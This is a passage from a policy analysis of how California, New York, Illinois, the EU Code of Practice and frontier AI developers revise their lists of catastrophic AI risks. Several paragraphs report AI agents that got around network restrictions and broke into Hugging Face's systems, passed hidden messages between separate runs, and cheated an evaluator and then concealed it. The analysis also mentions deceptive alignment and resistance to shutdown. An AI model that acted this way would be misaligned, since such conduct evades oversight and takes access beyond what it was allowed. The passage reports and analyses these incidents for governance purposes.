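Lawmakers have considered giving agencies more power. In 2024, amendments to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have let a new state division update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, partly because he thought a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but lawmakers replaced this with yearly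 recommendations, according to the committee's analysis. In Illinois, one 2026 bill in the General Assembly provided for rulemaking by the attorney general, and another directed a state department to review the definitions, but the law that passed includes neither provision.

Large developers can update their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risks. All three laws require them to set these thresholds, review their frameworks at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. (In Illinois, the duty to have a framework starts in 2028.) A company can therefore respond quickly to a new kind of biological danger, because CBRN weapons are already on the laws' list of risks, but it isn't required to respond to dangers outside that list.

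### A harm that isn't on the list

Suppose that in February 2027 a man uses a frontier model to phone hundreds of thousands of people in one city. The model imitates their relatives' voices and tells them that a dam has burst, and more than 50 people die in the rush to leave. The death toll meets the threshold in all three laws, but the man planned and supervised the calls, the model did as he told it, and he used no weapon. The deaths therefore wouldn't count as the result of a catastrophic risk.

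The developer would still have to publish a transparency report with each new model and, if it is a large developer, follow its framework. But it wouldn't have to report the calls to any of the three states, because their reporting rules apply to "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a listed catastrophic risk, thefts of a model and losses of control that injure people, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The developer also wouldn't have to add this kind of manipulation to its framework.

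Some developers, such as Google DeepMind, already cover manipulation in their frameworks voluntarily. States can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the laws define a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that broke its promise on manipulation could therefore argue that the promise was not part of its framework as the law defines it. How a court would rule is uncertain.

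The police would investigate the deaths, but it is less clear who would have raised the alarm beforehand if, say, an employee had seen in testing that the model was unusually good at this. SB 53's whistleblower section protects safety staff who report a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or a violation of the law, so this employee might have to rely on more general protections. Illinois offers better protection through its separate Whistleblower Act, which covers employees who, in good faith, tell the government about a substantial and specific danger to public safety, whatever its cause. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though New York's general labour law offers some protection.

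After the deaths, the agencies in New York and Illinois could mention the case in their yearly reports, which may include anything they consider relevant to frontier model safety. New York's office could also try to require reports on similar incidents without waiting for a new definition, though a developer might object that such a rule went beyond the purpose of the law.

Each state would need a new act to change the definition itself. The dates below assume that lawmakers start either as soon as the deaths happen or after an official recommendation.

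| | Earliest date if lawmakers start at once | If they wait for the review |
|---|---|---|
| California | When the governor signs, if two-thirds of each house vote for an urgent bill; otherwise 1 January 2028 | The review doesn't cover this definition |
| New York | When the governor signs, possibly in spring 2027 | 2028 |
| Illinois | When the governor signs, if the bill provides for it and passes by the end of May 2027; otherwise probably 1 January 2028 | 2029, if the agency reports on its deadline |

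The ordinary California date is the most realistic guide. SB 53 took almost nine months to pass, from 7 January to 29 September 2025, and another three to take effect. At the same pace, the revision would lag the deaths by about eleven months. The lag would be longer if the first evidence was an employee's test result in 2026.

New York has moved faster. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its entire text on 27 March 2026. The new version brought some key definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But the governor and legislative leaders had agreed on changes before she signed the original, so a disputed new category would probably take longer. The amended definitions don't apply until January 2027.

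Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to California's and New York's. Copying the definition makes compliance easier, but three legislatures then have to close the same gap separately. If only one state acted, the other two would still have the old list of risks.

### Certainty or flexibility

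The main argument for a fixed definition is that companies can know before they train a model whether the law will cover it. A large developer that breaks SB 53 can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and in New York and Illinois the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. If an agency could lower the threshold partway through a training run that takes months, the company might have duties it hadn't planned for.

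This is a better argument for giving notice than for leaving every change to the legislature. An agency could announce a new threshold a year ahead, or apply it only to training runs that start after a certain date. California's list of considerations shows that a law can build predictability into a review.

A stronger reason to keep the power with legislators is that an agency that could easily widen a definition could also easily narrow it. The White House could tell NIST to delete subjects from its risk framework without a vote in Congress. If a state agency could rewrite "catastrophic risk" by regulation, a governor who disliked the law could have the agency shorten the list. Legislators are also accountable to voters for deciding which harms companies must guard against.

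The drawback is that a state's response depends on whether its legislature is in session and whether legislators have time for the subject. A compromise would let an agency add a harm temporarily, with the addition expiring after about a year unless legislators confirmed it. Companies would get some warning, and the legislature would keep the final decision. None of the three laws provides for this.

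### Federal attempts to override state laws

Several federal proposals in 2026 could have limited states' power to revise their laws, but Congress had passed none by early December. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override.

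On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also uses the 10^26 threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would forbid states to create "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

A ban like that could take away much of states' power to widen their definitions while leaving them free to narrow those definitions. If California added manipulation to its list of catastrophic risks, developers would have to assess and report on something new, and they could argue that this was a new obligation. Lowering the compute threshold would raise the same problem. Raising the threshold or removing a harm from the list would add no obligations, so states could presumably still do that.

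Trahan proposed a different approach on 19 November. Under her "floor preemption", the federal bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave more protective ones in place. States could then add new harms, though someone would have to decide whether, for instance, a longer list with a higher threshold was "more protective". She hadn't published the full text by the end of November.

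Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, objected that a three-year override could stop states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. At the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, worried that states will adopt different definitions and leave companies unsure which apply. His concern is reasonable, since any state that revised its list alone would make the three laws less alike. The problem is smaller while all three use the same thresholds.

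The executive branch has pressured states without a new federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order doesn't change any state's definitions, but a legislature that wants to widen them has to consider the risk of a lawsuit and lost funding. In February 2026 the White House also wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader to oppose Fiefia's bill, which used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

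Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November's elections. This probably makes a broad federal override of state laws less likely from January 2027, when the new Congress starts and any bill left over from the old one must be reintroduced. A federal law could still influence the state definitions indirectly, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

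## What happens to a risk that no list names yet?

If a harm falls outside the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk, only a new act can add it. The EU's Code of Practice has a quicker route. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess the four named risks (CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and also search for others. Each company runs this search itself and decides what counts as a result.

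### How a company searches for other risks

Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company first lists the risks that could come from its model and might be systemic. It works from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

An appendix gives examples that go far beyond the four named risks, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, economic security, concentration of power and non-human welfare. It also listed non-consensual sexual images almost 17 months before the EU's ban on systems that make them began to apply. A signatory has to consider these examples, but it doesn't have to conclude that any of them is a systemic risk of its model.

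While compiling the list, the company must take into account:

- general information that isn't tied to one model, which it might get from research papers, incident databases, forecasts, or interviews with experts and the public
- what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including how people use them after release, serious incidents and near misses
- relevant information that the AI Office, the scientific panel or a body endorsed by the AI Office has published or sent to the company

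The last item gives the scientific panel some influence over every signatory. If the panel published an opinion on AI agents that together keep electricity prices high, the opinion wouldn't add price-fixing to the Code's list, but every signatory would have to consider it.

The company then weighs each risk on its list. Three characteristics are essential because they come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, and its effects must be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that use the model.

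Six others count in favour without being essential. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it:

- grows with the model's capabilities
- grows with the number of users
- can strike quickly
- can set off other harms
- is hard to reverse
- needs only a few people or events to cause a great deal of damage

The company also looks at the sources of the risk, such as what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and who has access to it. The chapter gives no scores or pass mark, so two careful companies could weigh the same evidence and disagree.

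If the company decides that a risk is systemic, it must treat that risk much like the four named ones. It writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The main concession is that the company can set thresholds using criteria other than measurable levels if levels don't suit the risk. For the four named risks, it must define measurable levels, including at least one that its model hasn't reached.

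If the company decides that a risk isn't systemic, none of this follows. The duty to bring in independent testers, for example, applies only to risks that the company has identified.

### Emotional dependence, step by step

Emotional dependence on a chatbot, where someone relies on it for comfort so heavily that their health or relationships suffer, is a useful test. There were already documented real-world cases by 2026, and it fits none of the four named risks well. Harmful manipulation is the closest, but the Code defines it as strategically distorting what people believe or do, which probably excludes an attachment that nobody planned.

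Suppose a signatory is about to release a new model for a chatbot with 50 million European users. The company can easily put dependence on its starting list, since public mental health is one of the appendix's examples. For evidence, it could read studies of heavy users, interview people who live alone, and analyse its own usage data while protecting privacy. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German report on a July 2026 meeting between the AI Office and signatories, says the Office explained that the risk assessment can draw on analysis of real use. The company may also have incident reports, because signatories must tell the AI Office within 15 days if they learn that their model led to serious harm to somebody's mental health.

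The company's lawyers would probably focus on whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. They could argue that it isn't, because people have become attached to much weaker chatbots. The best reply is that people may become far more attached to a model that remembers months of conversation and responds well to their moods. The company could check this by comparing users of its old and new models. The lawyers' argument would also exclude manipulation, which the Code names even though weaker models can manipulate people too.

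The other two essential characteristics are easier to meet. If 0.2% of the users (an invented figure) became seriously dependent, that would be 100,000 people, plausibly a "significant impact" on public health. The harm could also spread through other firms' products, since developers can build companion apps on the same model.

Dependence only partly fits the six contributing characteristics. It grows with the number of users and perhaps with capability, and it may be hard to reverse in some people. But it develops slowly, and large-scale damage requires many separate relationships.

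A company could reasonably decide either way. If it identified dependence as a systemic risk, it might write a scenario in which it retires a model and thousands of people lose a companion overnight. It might also limit the share of users who show signs of dependence, and change how the model responds to people who talk to it for hours every day. If it decided dependence wasn't systemic, it could release the model without doing any of this under the safety chapter.

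The chapter doesn't apply to a companion app built on a small model outside the systemic-risk class. The European Commission lists AI companions among the systems subject to transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to an AI, but these duties do little to help someone who knows this and depends on the app anyway.

### Who can contest a company's conclusion

The AI Office is the main check. A signatory must give it a report on each model by the time it releases the model. The Office can allow 15 more business days if the company acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. The report must describe how the company searched for risks of the five types and justify its account of the systemic risks it found. It doesn't have to list every risk the company considered and rejected, but the company must keep a record of its key decisions and hand it over if the Office asks.

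Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to back its questions with enforcement powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set of the first formal requests, sent late that month, covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Answers on those subjects show more about how well a company handles the risks it has identified than about whether it has missed one.

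Outsiders have much less power. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Researchers and charities can send evidence to the company, the AI Office or the panel, but the Code gives them no right of appeal. Independent testers are better placed, since a signatory can't normally delay their findings by more than 30 business days, but they might not be looking at a risk the company has ruled out.

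The AI Office could still find it hard to overturn a company's decision that dependence isn't a systemic risk. Signatories agree to interpret the criteria in good faith and with the aim of reducing systemic risk. They also accept a precautionary principle for risks where the science is incomplete, which helps the Office. But the company has most of the data, and the meaning of "specific to high-impact capabilities" is open to dispute.

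### How the Code itself changes

If the Code were formally changed, the AI Office would not need to have this argument with each company. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may facilitate updates in response to new technology, changes in the risk landscape or experience with the rules. The Code was published on 10 July 2025, so the first review is due by July 2027.

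By early December 2026, no one had publicly announced that a review had begun. The Commission's explanation of the process, last updated in July 2026, still describes reviews as future events.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the Code. None of the four appendices in the final safety chapter covers this. *From Code to Compliance*, an analysis by the European think tank interface, lists creating mechanisms for updating the Code among the tasks on which its success depends.

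The first Code took about a year to write, from July 2024 to July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the work, which involved over 1,400 participants, three rounds of consultation and 40 workshops. If the AI Office began a review in July 2027 and repeated that process, the Code would not have a fifth named risk until mid-2028. The Office may propose a faster procedure, and adding one risk should take less work than writing three chapters from scratch.

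Any new risk would also have to fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, because the Code can't create obligations that go beyond the Act. Companies don't have to accept an updated code either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign it, and they can withdraw at any time. A company outside the Code must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and it may receive more requests for information.

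Meanwhile, the Commission can clarify the Code without changing its wording. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis, with a checklist, of who inside a company should be responsible for managing systemic risk. A similar analysis of the search for unlisted risks could settle whether a harm that weaker models also cause can be "specific" to advanced ones, which would help with dependence.

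Signatories must also keep their own frameworks up to date, reassessing them every 12 months after a model's release, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that a risk has become unacceptable. The incident can involve a similar model from another company. Companies' frameworks may therefore change several times over two years in which the Code's text stays the same.

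### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published a beta version of its framework, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets thresholds for these and ties safeguards to them, but it sets no thresholds for its research categories, which cover risks it is still studying.

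OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the update as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

These criteria keep testers focused on disasters, but they make it hard to add slow harms to the list. Emotional dependence would probably fail on severity and on the last criterion, however many people it affected. Persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its list in April 2025, has a similar problem, since changes in public opinion are gradual and hard to measure.

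Manipulation has since returned in a different OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU Code names. Two months later, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI described how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026).

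OpenAI therefore has two lists, one that it chose and one that follows the regulator's. Anthropic similarly limits its main policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. This is good evidence that the Code affects what companies write down. It is harder to tell from outside whether managers give a risk in the compliance document as much attention as one in the main framework.

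According to The Decoder, the second version of the Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk doesn't increase. The Decoder also mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the rewrite to the July intrusion into Hugging Face's systems and to early evidence that Astra might be at the critical level for cybersecurity. It also says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The framework had a gap here, because OpenAI had used it mainly to decide whether a model was safe to release, and the July intrusion happened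 during internal testing.

Some of OpenAI's new safeguards came before its rewritten framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% more computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. By early December 2026, there was no clear sign that the company had published the rewritten framework.

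### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has revised its framework about every seven or eight months since May 2024. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) summarises the February 2025 version, which covers misuse and "deceptive alignment", where a model appears to cooperate with its overseers while working against them.

Version 3.0 added the harmful manipulation category in September 2025. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Because the definition requires misuse, it wouldn't cover a lonely user's attachment to a chatbot. Axios reported that the same version also addressed the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting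 it down or modifying it.

DeepMind probably had the EU in mind. Google DeepMind (2025) described a process of systematically identifying risks, analysing capabilities and explicitly deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These are the Code's main steps, in the same order. The Commission had published the Code ten weeks earlier, with manipulation on its list. In the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind says the framework addresses severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", a term from the AI Act. None of this proves that the Code caused the change, since DeepMind was also doing its own research on manipulation. King (2026) announced new findings from that research in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* in March 2026, six months after DeepMind added the category.

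Version 3.1 added the tracked capability levels in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, points out that this was the only version without a press release. DeepMind instead added a note to its September 2025 announcement, where someone who had already read the post could easily miss it.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic revises its policy most often and explains its changes most fully in public. Its changelog covers every version since September 2023 and usually gives reasons for the changes.

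The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. In the previous version, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. This was in effect a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 dropped that promise and divided the policy into measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

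Anthropic feared that one developer would pause while less careful ones carried on, but it acknowledged that this hadn't yet happened. It had also warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might drop key commitments if its rivals didn't make similar ones, so the old promise was somewhat less firm than it sounded.

Some commitments to delay remain, for what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models:

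- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

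Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. In April, Anthropic added to the changelog that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that is a statement of intent, not a commitment.

The definition of "highly capable" also depends on the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic revised on 2 April and again on 8 July 2026. A model is highly capable if it crosses that threshold. In July, Anthropic decided that steady progress wouldn't count as crossing it. This made the commitments to delay less likely to apply, along with the requirement for outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had proven difficult to define. That is believable, but a reader would have to follow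 the definition through three sections of the policy to see how much the change affects.

Under Version 3.0, Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, grades its own progress against it, and issues a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain how Anthropic decides which catastrophic risks to assess, so outsiders can at least see the criteria it uses to leave a risk out.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

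The EU limits how far this weakening can go for companies that signed the Code, including Anthropic. Signatories have agreed to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, whatever their rivals do. Some companies use "marginal risk" clauses, which let them justify a risk by pointing to the risks that others already create. At the July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office said that companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Each company still sets its own criteria for "acceptable", which leaves it a good deal of discretion.

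### Do companies revise fastest, and for whom?

The table lists every version of the three frameworks up to July 2026, together with OpenAI's announced rewrite.

| Version | Months since the last | Added or tightened | Removed or loosened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI beta, Dec 2023 | – | Four tracked risks | – | First version |
| OpenAI 2, 15 Apr 2025 | 15.9 | Research categories; reports on safeguards | Persuasion; option to relax safeguards if a rival has weaker ones | Focus on the risks that matter most |
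| OpenAI rewrite, announced 18 Aug 2026 | 16.1 | Stronger monitoring and containment during training | Unknown | July intrusion; Astra's cyber abilities |
| DeepMind 1.0, 17 May 2024 | – | First critical capability levels | – | First version |
| DeepMind 2.0, 4 Feb 2025 | 8.6 | Deceptive alignment | None clear | Models might deceive their overseers |
| DeepMind 3.0, 22 Sep 2025 | 7.6 | Harmful manipulation; resistance to shutdown; reviews of internal use | Redefined critical levels, possibly more narrowly | Keep the strictest rules for the gravest threats |
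| DeepMind 3.1, 17 Apr 2026 | 6.8 | Tracked capability levels | None clear | Catch less extreme risks earlier |
| Anthropic 1.0, 19 Sep 2023 | – | First safety levels | – | First version |
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 Oct 2024 | 12.9 | AI research threshold | Replication threshold became a checkpoint; less frequent testing | Old threshold too low; frequent tests crowded out better ones |
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 Mar 2025 | 5.5 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities don't come in neat levels |
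| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | 1.4 | – | Protection against sophisticated insiders under its stronger security standard | Theft by staff adds little to the risks in question |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | 9.4 | Roadmaps; risk reports; outside review | Promise to keep risk acceptable whatever rivals do | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| Anthropic 3.1, 2 Apr 2026 | 1.2 | Statement that it may pause in other cases | Unclear; redefined AI research threshold | Better reflect the original intent |
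| Anthropic 3.2, 29 Apr 2026 | 0.9 | More power for the trust that oversees the company | – | None stated |
| Anthropic 3.3, 26 May 2026 | 0.9 | Unclear; redefined threshold for novel weapons | Unclear | Track the actual threat better |
| Anthropic 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 1.4 | Disclosure of redactions | AI research threshold; fewer staff see full risk reports | Steady progress isn't acceleration; secrecy as the company grows |

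There is a strong case that companies should revise first. They test models months before release and then see how millions of people use them. They also don't need a vote. OpenAI announced its rewrite about a month after the July intrusion, whereas a delegated act realistically takes the Commission about 11 months. When Anthropic found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests, it could change the schedule itself.

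But the fast revisions in the table mostly adjust risks that a company already tracked. Four of Anthropic's five versions in 2026 came within seven weeks of the one before, and none of the four added a new kind of danger. Companies add new categories much less often, and they haven't consistently done so before regulators did. OpenAI was tracking persuasion 19 months before the EU published its Code but had dropped it by the time the Code came out, and DeepMind added manipulation only after that.

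The argument that companies revise in their own interest rests mainly on the direction and timing of the changes. At least five of Anthropic's eight revisions loosened something. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from its stronger security standard, eight days before it first applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Its argument about insiders may well be correct, and the same version kept the other protections. Still, a company can't expect outsiders to take its reasoning on trust when it decides a requirement is unnecessary just before having to meet it.

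Anthropic and OpenAI both cite competition as part of the reason for Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite and OpenAI's option to relax its safeguards, so there is less need to guess at their motives. A company can sincerely believe that falling behind would make the world less safe, but that belief is also very convenient for it. Anthropic partly addresses this conflict by requiring its board and its oversight trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. Its chief executive still proposes changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

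Self-interest can also push companies towards stricter rules. OpenAI's new monitoring uses a lot of computing power, and after the July intrusion the company had both safety and reputational reasons to accept that. But an incident like that embarrasses a company quickly and publicly, whereas emotional dependence may not, and may even increase revenue because dependent users are loyal.

On balance, companies' speed is most useful for risks they already track and that could damage them as well as the public. Their speed is much weaker evidence that they will catch a risk that is slow, spread thinly over many people, or profitable. For those risks, the Code's search is the better safeguard on paper, because a signatory has to consider public mental health whether or not it suits the business. But the signatory itself decides whether a risk is systemic, and it doesn't have to show anyone outside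 the company which risks it considered and rejected.

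## Who looks for new risks, and must anyone act on what they find?

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice judges for itself whether an unlisted risk is systemic. If it misses one, or has a reason to play one down, someone outside the company has to notice. Several organisations now regularly look for new AI risks and can publish what they find, but hardly anyone has a duty to respond.

### Scientists who review the research

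The best-known review is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. It grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, 100 experts guided the second edition, and 30 countries and international organisations backed it. The writers read research papers, test results and company documents, then set out where scientists agree and disagree. They don't recommend policies.

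The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In between, the team published two shorter "Key Updates", because AI can change significantly within months or even weeks, too fast for a yearly report to keep up. The October 2025 update covered new ways of training models and what the resulting abilities meant for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The November update covered safeguards and how companies manage risk.

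Agents were the main new worry in the second edition. At a February 2026 session, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio was asked what had changed since the first edition. He pointed to agents that can work for long periods, use credentials, go online and interact with each other, which leaves people with less oversight. By May, agents that OpenAI was training and testing had begun to get around network restrictions and pass messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. The warning came before these incidents, but none of the governments backing the report had committed to act on it.

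The United Nations has a newer review with a wider remit, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region. They serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, published on 1 July 2026, also concluded that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Those countries depend on others to look for new risks.

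The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel will write one report a year, and the next will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. On issues that can't wait for the next report, the panel writes short "thematic briefs", much like the Key Updates.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the first of these briefs, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, about two months after agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. The brief draws on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. It reports that agents communicated across separate runs, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that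 no human directed the individual steps.

Loss of control was already on the EU's list, so the panel added no new category. Its newer finding was that the governance problem is moving from models to agents, and that one local failure could spread across companies and borders. Lists and thresholds written for single models may miss such risks, because a company could test its model carefully, find nothing alarming, and still be surprised by what a thousand copies do together.

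Because it published so quickly, the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", which it expects to replace, and didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. A regulator deciding on a threshold would want both estimates.

### Testing models and counting incidents

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models itself. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models over two years. The institute also publishes individual results and shorter studies.

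One of the risks in that report was emotional dependence. About a third of the people the institute surveyed in the UK had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. The researchers also found that when an AI companion service went down, users on an online forum posted about anxiety, low mood and other symptoms that looked like withdrawal. This was five months before the European Commission marked AI companions for further monitoring.

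Testing has a big advantage over reading the literature, because the institute can see an ability growing before anyone has used it to cause harm. For example, it reported that models' success rate on its tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests took place in controlled settings, and the institute didn't find models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. However, the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so a developer that expected an embarrassing result could decline to take part.

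Since 2023, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has used software to collect news articles from around the world, group those about the same event and classify them, adding new entries continuously. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system has led to harm, and a hazard as one in which it plausibly could.

Someone has to search the monitor's data for new risks, because the monitor doesn't flag them. The European Commission did this for the yearly review that found the gap on intimate imagery. The database updates continuously, but the data were a year old by the time they reached the people who could propose a law.

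### The AI Office's own monitoring

The AI Office looks for risks and also has powers over the companies that cause them, or at least advises the Commission on using those powers. It buys much of the expertise from outside. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Five lots covered the Code's four named risks and "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth was for software to test agents.

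In late 2025 the European Commission awarded contracts for tools that let officials judge how the risk from powerful models is shifting. METR and Epoch AI are helping it spot signs of loss of control, and EquiStamp, an American company, stress-tests models for weaknesses that someone could misuse. Hiring outside help seems a sensible way to start, because the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

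The contracts were written around known risks, though, so contractors are less likely to find new ones. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Developers control access to the models, so it would be hard to find anyone with the necessary skills who hasn't worked with one, but the Commission is still relying on a contractor that needs the goodwill of the companies it helps to monitor.

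In November 2026 the AI Office presented a "stocktaking" of recent developments twice in one week, first to the Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society, and then to the member states on the AI Board. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) lists the subjects covered as AI capabilities, incidents, industrial application and the automation of AI research and development. The last is the most interesting for a list of risks because Anthropic and OpenAI already have thresholds for it, yet it isn't one of the Code's four named risks.

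The Commission's account of the meeting doesn't mention any decision about the stocktaking, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published the stocktaking's contents. The Board next meets in early March 2027.

At the other meeting, members of the Advisory Forum split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, which the office had proposed as subjects for advice (European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). Companions don't fit neatly into the Act's high-risk areas, and officials are still working out how the Act applies to agents. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, but it has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it considers whether to designate the model as having systemic risk.

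The office's monitoring is more directly linked to action than any other scan, because the same institution can use its enforcement powers on what it finds. But some of the Commission's allies think the office is too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said its working methods don't suit a technology that changes this fast.

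### China's yearly list

China has something closer to a list that officials revise on a schedule. A national standards committee, TC260, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and the second in September 2025. The framework is guidance, and it lists technical and management measures for each group of risks.

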